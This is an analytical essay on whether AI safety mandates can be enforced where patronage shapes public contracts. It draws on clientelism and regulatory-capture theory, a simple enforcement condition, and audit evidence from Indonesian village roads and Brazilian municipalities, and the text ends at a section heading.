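# Whether AI safety requirements hold up where public contracts serve patronage

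## AI safety rules, patronage and what it takes to enforce a rule

An AI safety mandate is a binding requirement on whoever supplies or uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It may require the supplier to test the system before anyone relies on it, assess whom it could harm, keep a person in charge of important decisions, or monitor the system and report serious failures. Some governments now writing such rules are in deploying countries, meaning countries where officials or firms use an AI system on people but usually did not develop it. Local officials have to enforce the rules there, whatever the developer may have promised in its own country.

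In many of these countries, politicians also trade public jobs and contracts for political support. The official who should inspect an AI supplier may owe the post to the politician who gave the supplier its contract. Whether a safety rule can work there is partly a question about AI but mostly one about enforcement, which economists and political scientists have studied for more than half a century.

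### How a mandate reaches a supplier

A government can bind a supplier through a clause in a public contract, a licence or approval the supplier needs before it may operate, or an audit.

Contracts give the government a simple way to enforce AI safety rules, since a buyer can refuse to pay. Chile has tried this, though as a high-income country it is an imperfect guide to poorer ones. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) describes how the public procurement agency, ChileCompra, and a university laboratory, GobLab UAI, spent two years on standard bidding documents for AI. They tested the documents on two purchases: a model to help the National Health Fund prevent fraud, and a tool to measure the quality of the legal services that the Public Defender's Office buys in. Agencies had to use these terms until December 2023, when, the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports,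 ChileCompra revoked them and other templates to adjust them to a new procurement law. The mandate therefore lapsed for a reason other than patronage. The guidance that ChileCompra issued that month gives similar advice but is not binding. Other governments make little use of contracts for this purpose. Sanchez-Graells, in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a report which found that states largely buy and deploy AI without adequate safeguards.

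Vietnam, a middle-income country, relies on approval. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) says the law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against set requirements, before it operates. After a serious incident, the firms involved must repair the fault and report it through a single government portal, and the regulator may suspend or recall the system. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, adds that the Prime Minister is to list the systems that need certification before use. Providers classify their own systems, according to the state news service VietnamPlus, so a provider that labels a high-risk system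 "medium" avoids the assessment unless somebody checks.

Kazakhstan, also a middle-income country, is an example of the audit route. The accounting firm EY (2025) explains that the owner of a high-risk system must obtain an audit before the system can join an official list of "trusted" systems. According to CADE's *Kazakhstan introduces audit requirement for high-risk AI systems*, the authorities have ten working days to review an application, which leaves little time for more than a check of the paperwork. Joining the list is optional, according to AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, although Khamidullina, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, notes that audits are mandatory for high-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure. EY says special private auditors do the audits, while AIPPI says the system's owner or holder conducts them. Both can be right if the owner hires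 the auditor, but then the auditor's income depends on the firm under inspection.

### Clientelism, capture and state capacity

Political scientists have never agreed on one definition of clientelism. In *Clientelism*, a review of the field, Hicken (2011) identifies four recurring elements: a personal tie between patron and client, a difference in rank, an expectation of future dealings, and contingency, meaning each side gives only because the other does. Every definition includes contingency, which separates clientelism from ordinary politics that favours one group over another. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra's party courted poor rural voters with cheap health care, but this was not clientelist because qualified voters in opposition areas received it too. Singapore's government did adopt a clientelist scheme in the 1980s, when it began to count votes by ward, roughly one apartment block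 each, and blocks that backed the opposition could expect to come last for repairs.

Clientelism, in the sense relevant to AI suppliers, is the exchange of public jobs, contracts or benefits for political support. A patronage network consists of the politicians, officials and firms tied together by these exchanges. Most of the research concerns votes, and a software company can deliver few of them. It can offer money and jobs, however. Hicken lists intervention with the bureaucracy among the things patrons give in return, and that could include speaking to the inspectorate on the company's behalf.

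Elections do not reliably end clientelism. Hicken reports that most scholars see strong party competition as a check on it, but a study of African elections found more clientelist voting in more competitive districts. Economic growth is somewhat more effective, since richer people's votes cost more to buy, but clientelism has often adapted and survived.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms or politicians it is meant to restrain, is a different problem from patronage and can arise without it. The idea is usually traced to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Critics think his claim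 is too strong, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists the words "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses.

Stigler adds that a captured rule may be enforced vigorously against rivals of the industry that captured it. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of rivals, and an AI licence could serve that purpose as well as a trucking rule did. A government might then cite the licences it had refused and the fines it had imposed as evidence of enforcement, while its friends' systems went unexamined.

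State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its own rules, which takes staff, money, information and freedom from interference. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries*, argued that reforms of water, power and other utilities had often disappointed because the theory behind them assumed rich-country institutions. Wren-Lewis (2010) names four weaknesses in *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries*, a fuller version of that survey: limited capacity, limited accountability, limited commitment (governments and firms reopen their contracts) and limited ability to raise revenue. He cites a survey of regulatory agencies which found that two thirds needed government approval for their budgets.

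A government can set up an agency that lacks the capacity to do its job. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) calls this isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of one that works elsewhere and so hides its own failure to function. Donors make matters worse when they reward the form and then give the new body tasks it cannot yet carry out, which the paper calls premature load bearing. An AI law with a risk classification, a register and an incident portal would look the same whether or not anyone read the incident reports.

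Some evidence suggests that a regulator governed by weak rules can be worse than none. Wren-Lewis analysed 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American countries between 1995 and 2007. Creating an independent agency was associated with more efficient firms where the rules governing the agency were strong, but the analysis suggested that it might reduce efficiency where they were weak. These data are observational, and countries that build good agencies probably differ in other ways too.

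### Unable or unwilling

A regulator that never fines anyone may lack the means, or it may have been told not to. In *Voting for Forbearance*, the political scientist Alisha Holland (2015) calls the second case forbearance, which she defines as leniency towards lawbreaking that is both intentional and revocable. It differs from weak enforcement, where the state lacks the capacity to enforce, and from legalisation, where the state has the capacity but gives up the right to punish. Because the politician can withdraw forbearance at any time, the beneficiary has a reason to stay loyal.

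Holland's own cases are squatters and street vendors. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 percent of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25 percent for one who would enforce it. Such forbearance can be open policy, with no exchange of favours, so Holland does not treat it as a kind of clientelism, but it becomes clientelist when it rewards loyalty. Holland quotes a line often ascribed to the Brazilian president Getúlio Vargas, "For my friends, everything; for my enemies, the law."

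Leniency towards an AI supplier would mostly help people who are already well off, and Holland expects voters of all incomes to dislike leniency of that kind. A politician would therefore have reason to grant it quietly, which makes it harder to detect. A lack of staff or money should weaken enforcement against all firms, so it is a poor explanation when inspectors fine unconnected firms and spare connected ones. Weak enforcement against all firms may still be deliberate, because, as Holland notes, governments can withdraw resources in order not to enforce. Wren-Lewis also reports that governments sometimes withhold funds from utility regulators to undermine them.

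### The enforcement condition

Consider a supplier that could save money by skipping the tests a mandate requires. Suppose it cares only about money and treats a risk of loss as equal to the average loss. It will then comply if

p × d × s × F > what it saves by cheating.

The expected penalty for cheating is p × d × s × F. Here p is the chance that an inspector looks at the system, d is the chance that an honest finding gets reported, s is the chance that a reported finding leads to punishment, and F is the penalty.

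Suppose, with invented figures, that the supplier saves 200,000 by skipping the tests and the fine F is 1,000,000. Inspectors visit half the time (p = 0.5) and four in five honest findings reach the regulator (d = 0.8). If the regulator acts on 80% of the reports it receives (s = 0.8), the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 320,000, so the supplier runs the tests. If a patron's intervention cuts s to 0.3, the expected penalty drops to 120,000 and the supplier cheats, although the law, the fine and the number of inspections are unchanged.

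Because the terms multiply, a higher value for one can offset a lower value for another, but only up to a point. With s = 0.3, inspecting every system would raise the expected penalty to 240,000, enough to deter this supplier. If s fell below 0.2, the same fine would not deter it even if every system were inspected and every report were honest. Similarly, Akella and Cannon argue in *Strengthening the Weakest Links* that catching more poachers achieves little while courts seldom convict them.

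The condition is a simplification. Some suppliers comply because they want a safe product or worry about their reputation, and others are too incompetent to pass the tests whatever the fine. It also assumes that an inspector who looks for a fault will find it, which is a less safe assumption for software than for a road.

### How patronage lowers each term

Patronage can lower p before any inspection begins. A minister can cut the inspectorate's travel money or fill its posts with party workers who cannot read a test report. An inspector can also take a bribe not to inspect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a payment to stop monitoring, which lowers p, from the more familiar payment for a false report, which lowers d.

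The theory of the false report comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), in which a principal relies on a supervisor for information about an agent. In one example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and counts the faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the engineer and the worker cannot make side deals, the principal can pay the engineer a flat wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal learns the truth at little cost. If they can make side deals, they do best to report few faults and share whatever the principal pays for good work. The engineer's reports become worthless, and the principal would do as well without an engineer.

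Tirole argues that a supervisor can still be useful if the principal can observe something else that is correlated with quality. Back-checks apply this idea: a second, independent measurement shows whether the first inspector told the truth.

The side deal can be made without cash. Tirole's examples include defence contractors who give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with and take the blame for officials' failures. Because the courts rarely enforce such bargains, the bargains depend on the two sides meeting again, so Tirole recommends short relationships, rotation and independent auditors. Patronage works against all of these remedies. Hicken describes clientelism as a relationship that both sides expect to continue, and an inspector and a supplier may belong to the same network for longer than either holds a particular post.

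Another remedy is to reward inspectors for each finding. In Wren-Lewis's version of the model, a regulator can hide evidence but cannot invent it, and a bribe loses part of its value because the parties must conceal it, so the government can outbid the firm. In the example above, with s = 0.8, a finding would cost the supplier 800,000 on average, so it would pay up to that much to suppress it. If concealment wastes half the bribe, the inspector receives at most 400,000, and a slightly larger reward would outbid the supplier. Simply raising F is a problem because a heavier fine also makes a bigger bribe worth offering. If inspectors could invent faults, they might use the reward to extort money from honest suppliers.

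These remedies all assume a principal who wants the truth. Where the politician at the top belongs to the supplier's network, a truthful report changes little. Forbearance lowers s, and F shrinks when a government renegotiates the contract that contains the penalty. Wren-Lewis cites research on Latin America, where more than 40 percent of concessions outside telecommunications were renegotiated between 1985 and 2000, most of them at the government's request. The penalty also includes the loss of future business, which a government can cancel with a direct award, a public contract given to a chosen supplier without competitive bidding. Tirole cites a study of American defence procurement that found many companies won attractive new work after plainly unsatisfactory jobs.

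Few audits of AI systems have been published yet, so the best tests of each of these terms come from older kinds of inspection. The first test is of p, the chance of inspection, on village roads in Indonesia.

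## Indonesia: audits of village road projects

More inspection might not reduce theft, because officials can bribe inspectors with a share of what they steal. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested this with a randomised experiment on 608 village roads in the Indonesian provinces of East and Central Java. The experiment assigned audits by lottery so that researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the audits.

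Villages built the roads under the Kecamatan (subdistrict) Development Project, a national programme supported by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget. Most often it used the money to cover a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel so that it was usable in the rainy season. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road without a contractor.

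The programme already had safeguards. BPKP, the government's development audit agency, audited about 4 percent of projects. The programme also paid the money in three instalments, and the team had to explain its spending at an open village meeting before receiving the next one. But only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came to these meetings, and most of those who came belonged to the village elite.

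Stealing from the projects was fairly easy. A supplier could write a receipt for more rock than it had delivered and share the extra money with the team. The team could also bill the programme for wages when villagers had worked unpaid, as they customarily do on such projects.

### How Olken measured missing expenditures

Olken measured corruption through missing expenditures, the gap between what officials reported spending and what independent engineers estimated the work cost. Many other studies rely on what people believe about corruption.

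After each road was finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along it and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. They used these measurements and the road's length and width to calculate the quantity of each material. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers, truck drivers and recent buyers outside the village, and asked workers which tasks had been paid and at what wage. Nobody told the villages about the engineers' survey until the engineers arrived, and Olken kept it separate from the government's audits.

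Some material is lost without theft, because sand blows off trucks and gravel slips between the rocks. To estimate these losses, the research team built four 60-metre test roads, measured everything that went into them and then dug them up in the same way as the village roads. For every 1.75 cubic metres of gravel that went into a test road, the engineers found only one. Olken corrected the village figures accordingly.

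The measure is the logarithm of reported spending minus the logarithm of estimated actual spending, which is roughly the percentage missing. If a village reported 80 million rupiah and the engineers estimated 63 million, the result would be 0.24, or 24 percent, which was also the average across the villages in the study. Olken advises caution about this level because it depends on the test roads. Comparing audited and unaudited villages is safer because the same corrections apply to both.

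### From a 4 percent chance of audit to certainty

The lottery put 283 villages in the audit group and left 325 with the usual 4 percent chance of an audit. It assigned whole subdistricts together because officials might have worried that auditors visiting a neighbouring village would visit theirs too. The villages learned the result after the programme had fixed their budgets but before they bought any materials, so they could not choose a different project in response.

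A letter from BPKP then confirmed the audit. To show that the threat was real, auditors visited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction and presented their findings at a public meeting. After construction, they audited every village in the group and again reported their findings at a public meeting. The engineers took their measurements before these final audits.

Missing expenditures were 27.7 percent in the unaudited villages and 19.2 percent in the audited ones, a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30 percent. If audits had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the reduction was 9.1 points, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 3 percent of the time.

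When Olken compared villages only within the groups used for the lottery, the estimate for roads alone fell to 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Olken attributes this to the loss of 13 of the 50 groups from the comparison because they contained only audited or only unaudited villages. With the smaller works included, the same method still gave 9.0 points. Olken's summary figure of about eight points is reasonable, but less certain than it looks when quoted alone.

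Audits reduced missing spending mainly by narrowing the gap between the quantities of materials villages reported and the quantities they used. Even unaudited villages reported prices close to the true ones, presumably because an auditor can check the price of gravel more easily than the amount under a road. Olken also tested whether audits had brought in better builders. Better builders should also have done inexpensive tasks well, such as compacting the surface, but that work did not improve. Audited villages appear to have spent more on the roads rather than changed what they reported, although that result was not statistically significant.

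### What the auditors found, and who paid for it

BPKP's auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages they audited. Most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger correctly, 38 percent had not followed the rules for buying materials, and 17 percent lacked some receipts. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it does not prove theft.

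Olken records no prosecutions resulting from the audits, and concludes that very few cases, if any, had enough evidence for one. Prosecutions of village officials were rare generally. More often, the programme made officials who had stolen money return it in public, which could be seriously humiliating in a village. A village with a bad report also risked losing later grants.

The village head might also lose the next election. Olken's working paper, *Monitoring Corruption* (2005), estimates that audits cut missing expenditures by 31 percentage points where an election was due within two years. The effect was strongest where the head had narrowly won the previous election, and it disappeared where the next one was further off. The published article estimates the loss at about 6 percent in audited villages with an election approaching.

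These figures deserve less weight than the main result. The lottery did not assign election dates, so villages with early elections may have differed in other ways, and the comparison splits the sample into smaller groups. Still, the comparison suggests that inspection works better when somebody can punish what it reveals. Voters can do this only if they are free to vote against the village head. Where families depend on the head for jobs or benefits, the head may lose few votes after a bad audit report.

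### Why a suspect agency still had an effect

BPKP was "often considered corrupt", according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research network to which Olken belongs. Olken could check how honest the auditors were because the engineers filled in the same checklist without sharing their answers. The two sets of scores agreed more often than expected by chance. Villages that the auditors scored one standard deviation higher on administration had 5.5 percentage points less missing from their roads. Olken concludes that the auditors were "not completely corrupt".

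The auditors' scores for physical construction did not predict how much money was missing. Their review of the paperwork predicted theft better, though it could not prove any.

Another possible explanation is that village officials overestimated the auditors' honesty or doubted they could arrange a bribe in time. Engineers measured the roads before the final audits, so the reduction reflects what officials expected the auditors to do. Villages with an early audit did no better than those still waiting for one, so Olken attributes the reduction to the threat of an audit rather than to any repairs the auditors ordered.

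It probably also mattered that the village and the auditors had no history together. Olken warns that villages audited year after year might learn whom to pay. He suggests rotating the auditors, as Tirole does, or combining fewer audits with heavier punishment. The public meeting may have helped too, because an auditor who had taken a bribe would have had to present a false report to people who used the road. The experiment did not test these explanations separately, since every audited village received the whole package.

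Other audits have failed. De La O, Fernández-Vázquez and Martel García (2023) ran a pre-registered experiment, with their analysis plan published in advance, and found that federal and state audits did not increase compliance with a grant programme for municipal infrastructure. J-PAL's *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits* (2020), which reviews 21 studies, is more positive overall. It concludes that audits in poorer countries worked better where the government could enforce penalties, where many people heard the results, or where the system rewarded honesty.

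### Relatives on the payroll

The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but not who got the jobs. Olken measured that with a household survey. In unaudited villages, officials' relatives were no more likely than anyone else to have paid work on the road. Audits raised the chance by about 8 percentage points for relatives of village government officials and by 14 points for relatives of the project's head. These effects are large, since only 30 percent of all households had such work.

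A team that feared the auditors might have had an honest reason to hire relatives, because it trusted them to work hard. Olken reasons that such a team would also have hired more people with many other social ties in the village, which did not happen. Officials' relatives were also more likely to hold the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken regards this evidence as suggestive and leaves the question open.

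If the hiring was a substitute for theft, corruption fell by less than missing expenditures did. It still fell, because the roads contained more material. Jobs are also the usual form of patronage, so an audit that protects the money but ignores the hiring might leave a village head with nearly as much to offer supporters as before.

### Villagers as monitors

Olken tested a cheaper kind of monitoring in the same villages. In Java it is rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who is invited. In about a third of the villages, chosen by a separate lottery, the research team sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each accountability meeting, enough for roughly every second household. In another third, it sent the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached. Villagers put the completed forms in a sealed box, and a team member read a summary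 aloud at the meeting.

Invitations raised attendance by about 15 villagers per meeting, or 40 percent, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. But meetings became only 2.7 percentage points more likely to discuss a problem that might involve corruption. Across all the villages, just 3 percent of meetings took serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back.

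Neither scheme measurably reduced overall missing expenditures. Invitations reduced missing wages by between 14 and 22 percentage points, depending on the method of analysis, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up a much larger share of the cost. Olken argues that a worker whose wages disappear has a personal reason to complain, whereas a thin layer of rock costs each villager only a little, so everyone hopes that somebody else will object. Villagers' ignorance is a less likely explanation, because in related work Olken found that their suspicions were related to overpricing of materials but almost unrelated to missing wages.

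The village elite could also distort the monitoring. A further lottery decided whether schoolchildren or neighbourhood heads delivered the invitations and comment forms. The forms reduced missing expenditures by 5 to 9 points when schoolchildren delivered them, although not every version of that estimate was statistically significant. They had no effect when the heads delivered them. The forms the heads delivered also came back with more favourable ratings, which suggests that the heads had given them to their friends.

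Evidence on citizen monitoring from elsewhere is mixed. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, cite one study, by Björkman and Svensson, in which public services improved when citizens helped hold officials to account, and two others that found little benefit. Buntaine and Daniels (2020), in *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, suggest that citizen monitoring often fails because the information may never reach officials with the authority to punish.

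### Did the audits discourage the villagers?

Gonzalez and colleagues reanalysed Olken's data and reached a more hopeful view of the villagers. Because the two lotteries overlapped, about half the villages with a participation scheme also expected an audit. The reanalysis combined the invitation and comment-form villages, then separated them by whether they expected an audit and by method of delivery.

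| Missing expenditures on the road | No participation scheme | Scheme through schools | Scheme through neighbourhood heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 4 percent chance of audit | 30.3% | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| Certain audit | 19.2% | 20.1% | 18.2% |

Without an audit, a scheme run through the schools did almost as well as an audit alone. With one, it added nothing. The published version, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2025), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reports that the effect of citizen monitoring drops by more than 90 percent when the government audits the village as well. (Olken's figure of 27.7 percent is lower than the 30.3 in the table because it averages all the unaudited villages, including those with participation schemes.)

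They favour the explanation that villagers see less point in speaking up when professional auditors are coming anyway. Participation schemes led villagers to raise more problems, and meetings to take serious action more often, only where no audit was due. The evidence on attendance is weaker. The schemes drew about 13 extra ordinary villagers to a meeting in unaudited villages and 10 to 11 in audited ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

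A simpler possibility is that audited villages had less theft to complain about. The table also divides 477 villages into six groups, and the difference between audited and unaudited villages in the effect of the school-run schemes only just passes a lenient statistical test. The reanalysis gives a good reason not to dismiss citizen monitoring, but the claim that audits suppress such monitoring needs an experiment designed to test it.

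### Costs and benefits

Olken estimated that an audit cost $335, or $500 after including the economic harm of raising that money through taxes and the time villagers spent at meetings. Each audited village gained about $1,213, nearly all of it from a road that would last longer. Olken then subtracted the $468 that corrupt officials no longer received, cautiously assuming that their income counts as much as anyone else's, leaving a net benefit of $245 per village.

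That figure depends on an assumption that each dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in lost use of the road. Leaving that assumption aside, the audits cost $335 and prevented $468 of theft. Olken adds that a 25 or 50 percent chance of audit might have achieved most of the benefit for much less money, but the experiment did not test either rate.

Gonzalez and colleagues put the net benefit of school-run participation at $714 per village, almost three times that of the audits. However, they counted only the villagers' time as a cost. The scheme also required people to print and distribute hundreds of invitations and collect the forms, and Olken's project paid for extra snacks. Citizen monitoring may well be cheaper than audits, but probably by a smaller margin.

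For an AI mandate, the experiment suggests that a government with a poorly regarded inspectorate can still gain by making inspection certain and announcing it in advance. It would also need people outside the inspectorate to measure separately how the AI system performs, since the effect of the audits could be seen only from the holes engineers dug in the roads. More than two thirds of the loss remained even with a 100 percent chance of an audit, so any further reduction would have had to come from better evidence or more certain punishment.

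## Brazil: municipalities chosen for audit by lottery

Brazil's federal government chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery, so mayors, unlike the villages in Olken's Indonesian experiment, could not know that auditors were coming. The Brazilian programme also ran for much longer, and police, prosecutors and courts could act on its reports. It therefore gives better evidence on the chance that a finding leads to punishment, which is the term s in the enforcement condition.

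### How the programme worked

Brazilian municipalities run primary schools, health care and sanitation, largely with federal money that an elected mayor and a local council allocate. In 2003 the federal government created the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU, its Portuguese initials), which soon began auditing how municipalities spent this money. According to *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016), CGU chose municipalities in public draws held alongside the national lottery. After a small start, it picked about 60 every two to four months. Nearly every municipality with up to 500,000 inhabitants was eligible, with an average 1.3 percent chance of being picked in any one draw. By February 2015 CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, about a third of the country's total.

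After each draw, CGU chose federal projects at random from the previous three or four years, such as a school building or a purchase of medicine. It then sent 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks. The auditors had won their posts in a competitive examination and earned high salaries. They could not choose what to inspect, and if they saw signs of corruption elsewhere, they had to ask headquarters for a new order. A mayor therefore had no say in the draw or in the auditors' careers, and little time to get to know them.

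In Chaval, a municipality in Ceará, one of the 25 inspection orders concerned school buses. The auditors found that a representative of the mayor had withdrawn R$1,200 by cheque without proving how the money was spent, which they classed as a moderate irregularity. They also found that the firm and the sum in the transport contract did not match the original proposal, which they classed as severe. CGU published its reports online and sent them to the federal audit court, public prosecutors, the Federal Police and the municipal council.

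### Measuring the effect of a past audit

These data show corruption only where auditors have been, so researchers cannot compare audited municipalities with the rest. Avis and colleagues instead compared municipalities that had been audited before with those audited for the first time, which was possible because the lottery sometimes drew the same place again. By 2015, 253 municipalities had been audited twice, 18 three times and one four times. In the 30th lottery, 19 of the 60 municipalities had been audited before. Within each state, only chance determined which group a municipality was in, so a difference in what the auditors found can be attributed to the earlier audit.

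The researchers counted moderate and severe irregularities as corruption and procedural ones as mismanagement. Municipalities with a past audit had 7.9 percent fewer acts of corruption but no measurable change in mismanagement. The average municipality received R$15 million a year in federal transfers, and auditors found that about 30 percent of the funds they examined had been diverted. Based on those figures, an audit saved about R$355,000 a year.

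Both groups faced the same chance of another audit, so the improvement came from what people learned from the earlier audit or from its effect on who held office. News of audits also spread to neighbouring municipalities. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5 percent less corruption. In those without local radio or television, a neighbour's audit had no detectable effect. If unaudited municipalities were learning from their neighbours, the comparison understates the programme's benefit.

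Olken could check the Indonesian auditors against independent engineers, whereas the Brazilian estimate depends on the auditors' own reports. Earlier research by Ferraz and Finan found no sign that the auditors manipulated those reports. Mayors might still have learned to hide theft better. Avis and colleagues looked for this and found no shift between embezzlement, rigged procurement and inflated invoices, and no change in how municipalities divided their budgets. Auditors also did not find less corruption when they returned to the same sectors. These tests make better hiding a less likely explanation but cannot rule it out, because well-hidden theft would not appear in any report.

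Avis and colleagues describe an experiment within the programme in which CGU told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised the group's audit risk by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig, who evaluated the experiment, found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent. The result gives some support to Olken's earlier suggestion that a 25 percent chance of audit might achieve much of what a certain audit did, although the two studies measured different things.

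### Voters or prosecutors

An audit can deter a mayor from stealing because voters may read the report or because prosecutors may. To separate these effects, Avis and colleagues built a model in which a mayor can serve two consecutive terms and chooses how much effort, e, to put into stealing. The mayor gains e and loses e²/2γ, which stands for legal trouble and damage to reputation. A lower γ means a larger loss for the same e.

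Mayors in their second term cannot run again, so they weigh only these costs and choose e = γ. First-term mayors also want to be re-elected, and choose

e = γ × [1 − βχη(γ/2 + E)].

Here χ is the chance that voters find out what the mayor took, η is how strongly votes respond, β is the weight the mayor gives to the future, and E is the satisfaction of holding office. If voters never find out, χ is zero, the bracket equals one, and a first-term mayor steals as much as a second-term one.

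The researchers fitted the model to 319 audits from the year and a half before the 2012 elections. Their estimate of χ was indistinguishable from zero in municipalities with and without an earlier audit, while γ was lower in those with one. In this version of the paper, non-electoral costs account for 94 percent of the fall in corruption. In simulations, raising those costs by 5 percent cut corruption by about 20 percent. A 5-percentage-point increase in the chance that voters would find out about corruption cut it by 9 percent among first-term mayors and 1 percent among second-term mayors.

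The 94 percent estimate is uncertain, because a gap in γ as large as the one found would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. It is also not the share due to courts, because non-electoral costs include shame and the fear of another audit. But a simpler comparison points the same way. Where a municipality had two audits of the same mayor's term, so that no election could have changed who was in charge, corruption was 12.7 percent lower than in municipalities without a past audit. The reduction was not detectably different for mayors who could not run again, although that estimate is imprecise.

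After an audit, the chance of a police crackdown on corruption or a mayor's conviction rose by 0.5 percentage points from a base of 2.6 percent, an increase of about 20 percent.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan found that when audit reports came out before the 2004 elections, voters punished corrupt mayors and rewarded honest ones. Avis, Ferraz and Finan later ran a similar test on the 2008 elections and found no statistical evidence of this effect. One possible reason is that CGU had at first issued summaries that served as press releases, then began posting only the full reports, which were harder for voters and journalists to use. Audits also became less frequent after 2008, which left fewer municipalities for comparison. Voters may therefore still respond to audit findings where someone puts them into a form they can read.

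### Did audits reduce clientelism?

Stolen money often pays for campaign gifts, so an audit that reduces theft might also reduce clientelism. But a mayor who has lost votes after a bad report might try to buy them back. In *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2023) tested these possibilities with a survey of poor rural households in Brazil's semi-arid zone, most of which lies in the Northeast. They had originally designed the survey for an experiment with water cisterns. It covered 40 municipalities, 15 of which had been audited after being drawn in the lottery. They interviewed 3,685 people just after the municipal elections of October 2012 and 3,761 people a year later.

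In municipalities without an audit, 5.9 percent of respondents had received private goods from a campaign visit in 2012. Audits reduced that share by 3.0 percentage points, or 51 percent. They also led to a 21 percent drop in the share of people who asked a politician for private help and a 44 percent drop in the share whose request a politician granted, although politicians promised as much as before.

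People's relationships with local politicians seem to have weakened. The share who talked to a local politician at least monthly outside the campaign fell by 5.7 percentage points, from 14.7 percent. In a hypothetical trust game, people in audited municipalities also expected the councillor they had voted for to reciprocate less.

The effect of audits faded over time. Audits during the mayoral term just before the survey reduced requests by 4.9 points, while older audits reduced them by only 1.3 points, a reduction that could be due to chance. Recent audits had their largest effects in the election year. A programme that reached a municipality once in a decade would therefore have no effect on most elections.

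The sample is small for such a question, with only seven municipalities audited in the most recent term. People may also be less willing to admit receiving a gift after an audit, although the result held when interviewers asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received one. The survey measured gifts and favours to poor households, but not the jobs or contracts that politicians and suppliers usually exchange.

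### Jobs and officials

Two studies of the same lottery reached results on public hiring that are difficult to reconcile. Gonzales (2021), in *The Political Economy of Government Audits*, found that mayors hired more public employees after an audit, especially where auditors had uncovered more corruption, and interprets the hiring as patronage to replace lost votes. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2021), in *Audits and Government Hiring Practices*, found that audited municipalities used less labour for a given level of services and relied more on merit when hiring. If Gonzales is right, the audits had a side effect like the one Olken suspected in Indonesia, where officials' relatives got more of the paid work. The fall in campaign gifts does not show which study is right, because a mayor could give out fewer gifts and more jobs.

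Ferrali and Kim (2021), in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that senior municipal officials below the mayor did not leave or lose their jobs more often after an audit, even where auditors had found the most corruption. They followed the careers of about 275,000 officials between 2006 and 2015, comparing audited municipalities with those still waiting for an audit. The only improvement was in management practices, such as formal procedures for recording contracts. It was small, appeared only in the most corrupt third of municipalities and lasted four or five years.

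The mayor had wide discretion to hire and dismiss these officials. Ferrali and Kim could not tell whether the officials kept their jobs because fear of audits had made them honest or because nobody punished dishonesty.

Other versions of the research reach a different result. In a seminar abstract that also describes 275,000 officials, Ferrali reports that audits raised the risk of dismissal, mostly for less educated staff without tenure, who were not necessarily the most corrupt. *Audits and Bureaucratic Corruption*, apparently a later version covering 15 years of audits and 1.1 million officials, also reports more interrupted careers, especially among members of the mayor's party. Dismissals were concentrated under mayors who could not run again, perhaps because they wanted to clean up their records before leaving. Because the finding reversed between versions, the evidence on officials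 does not support a strong claim either way.

### From the lottery to risk scores

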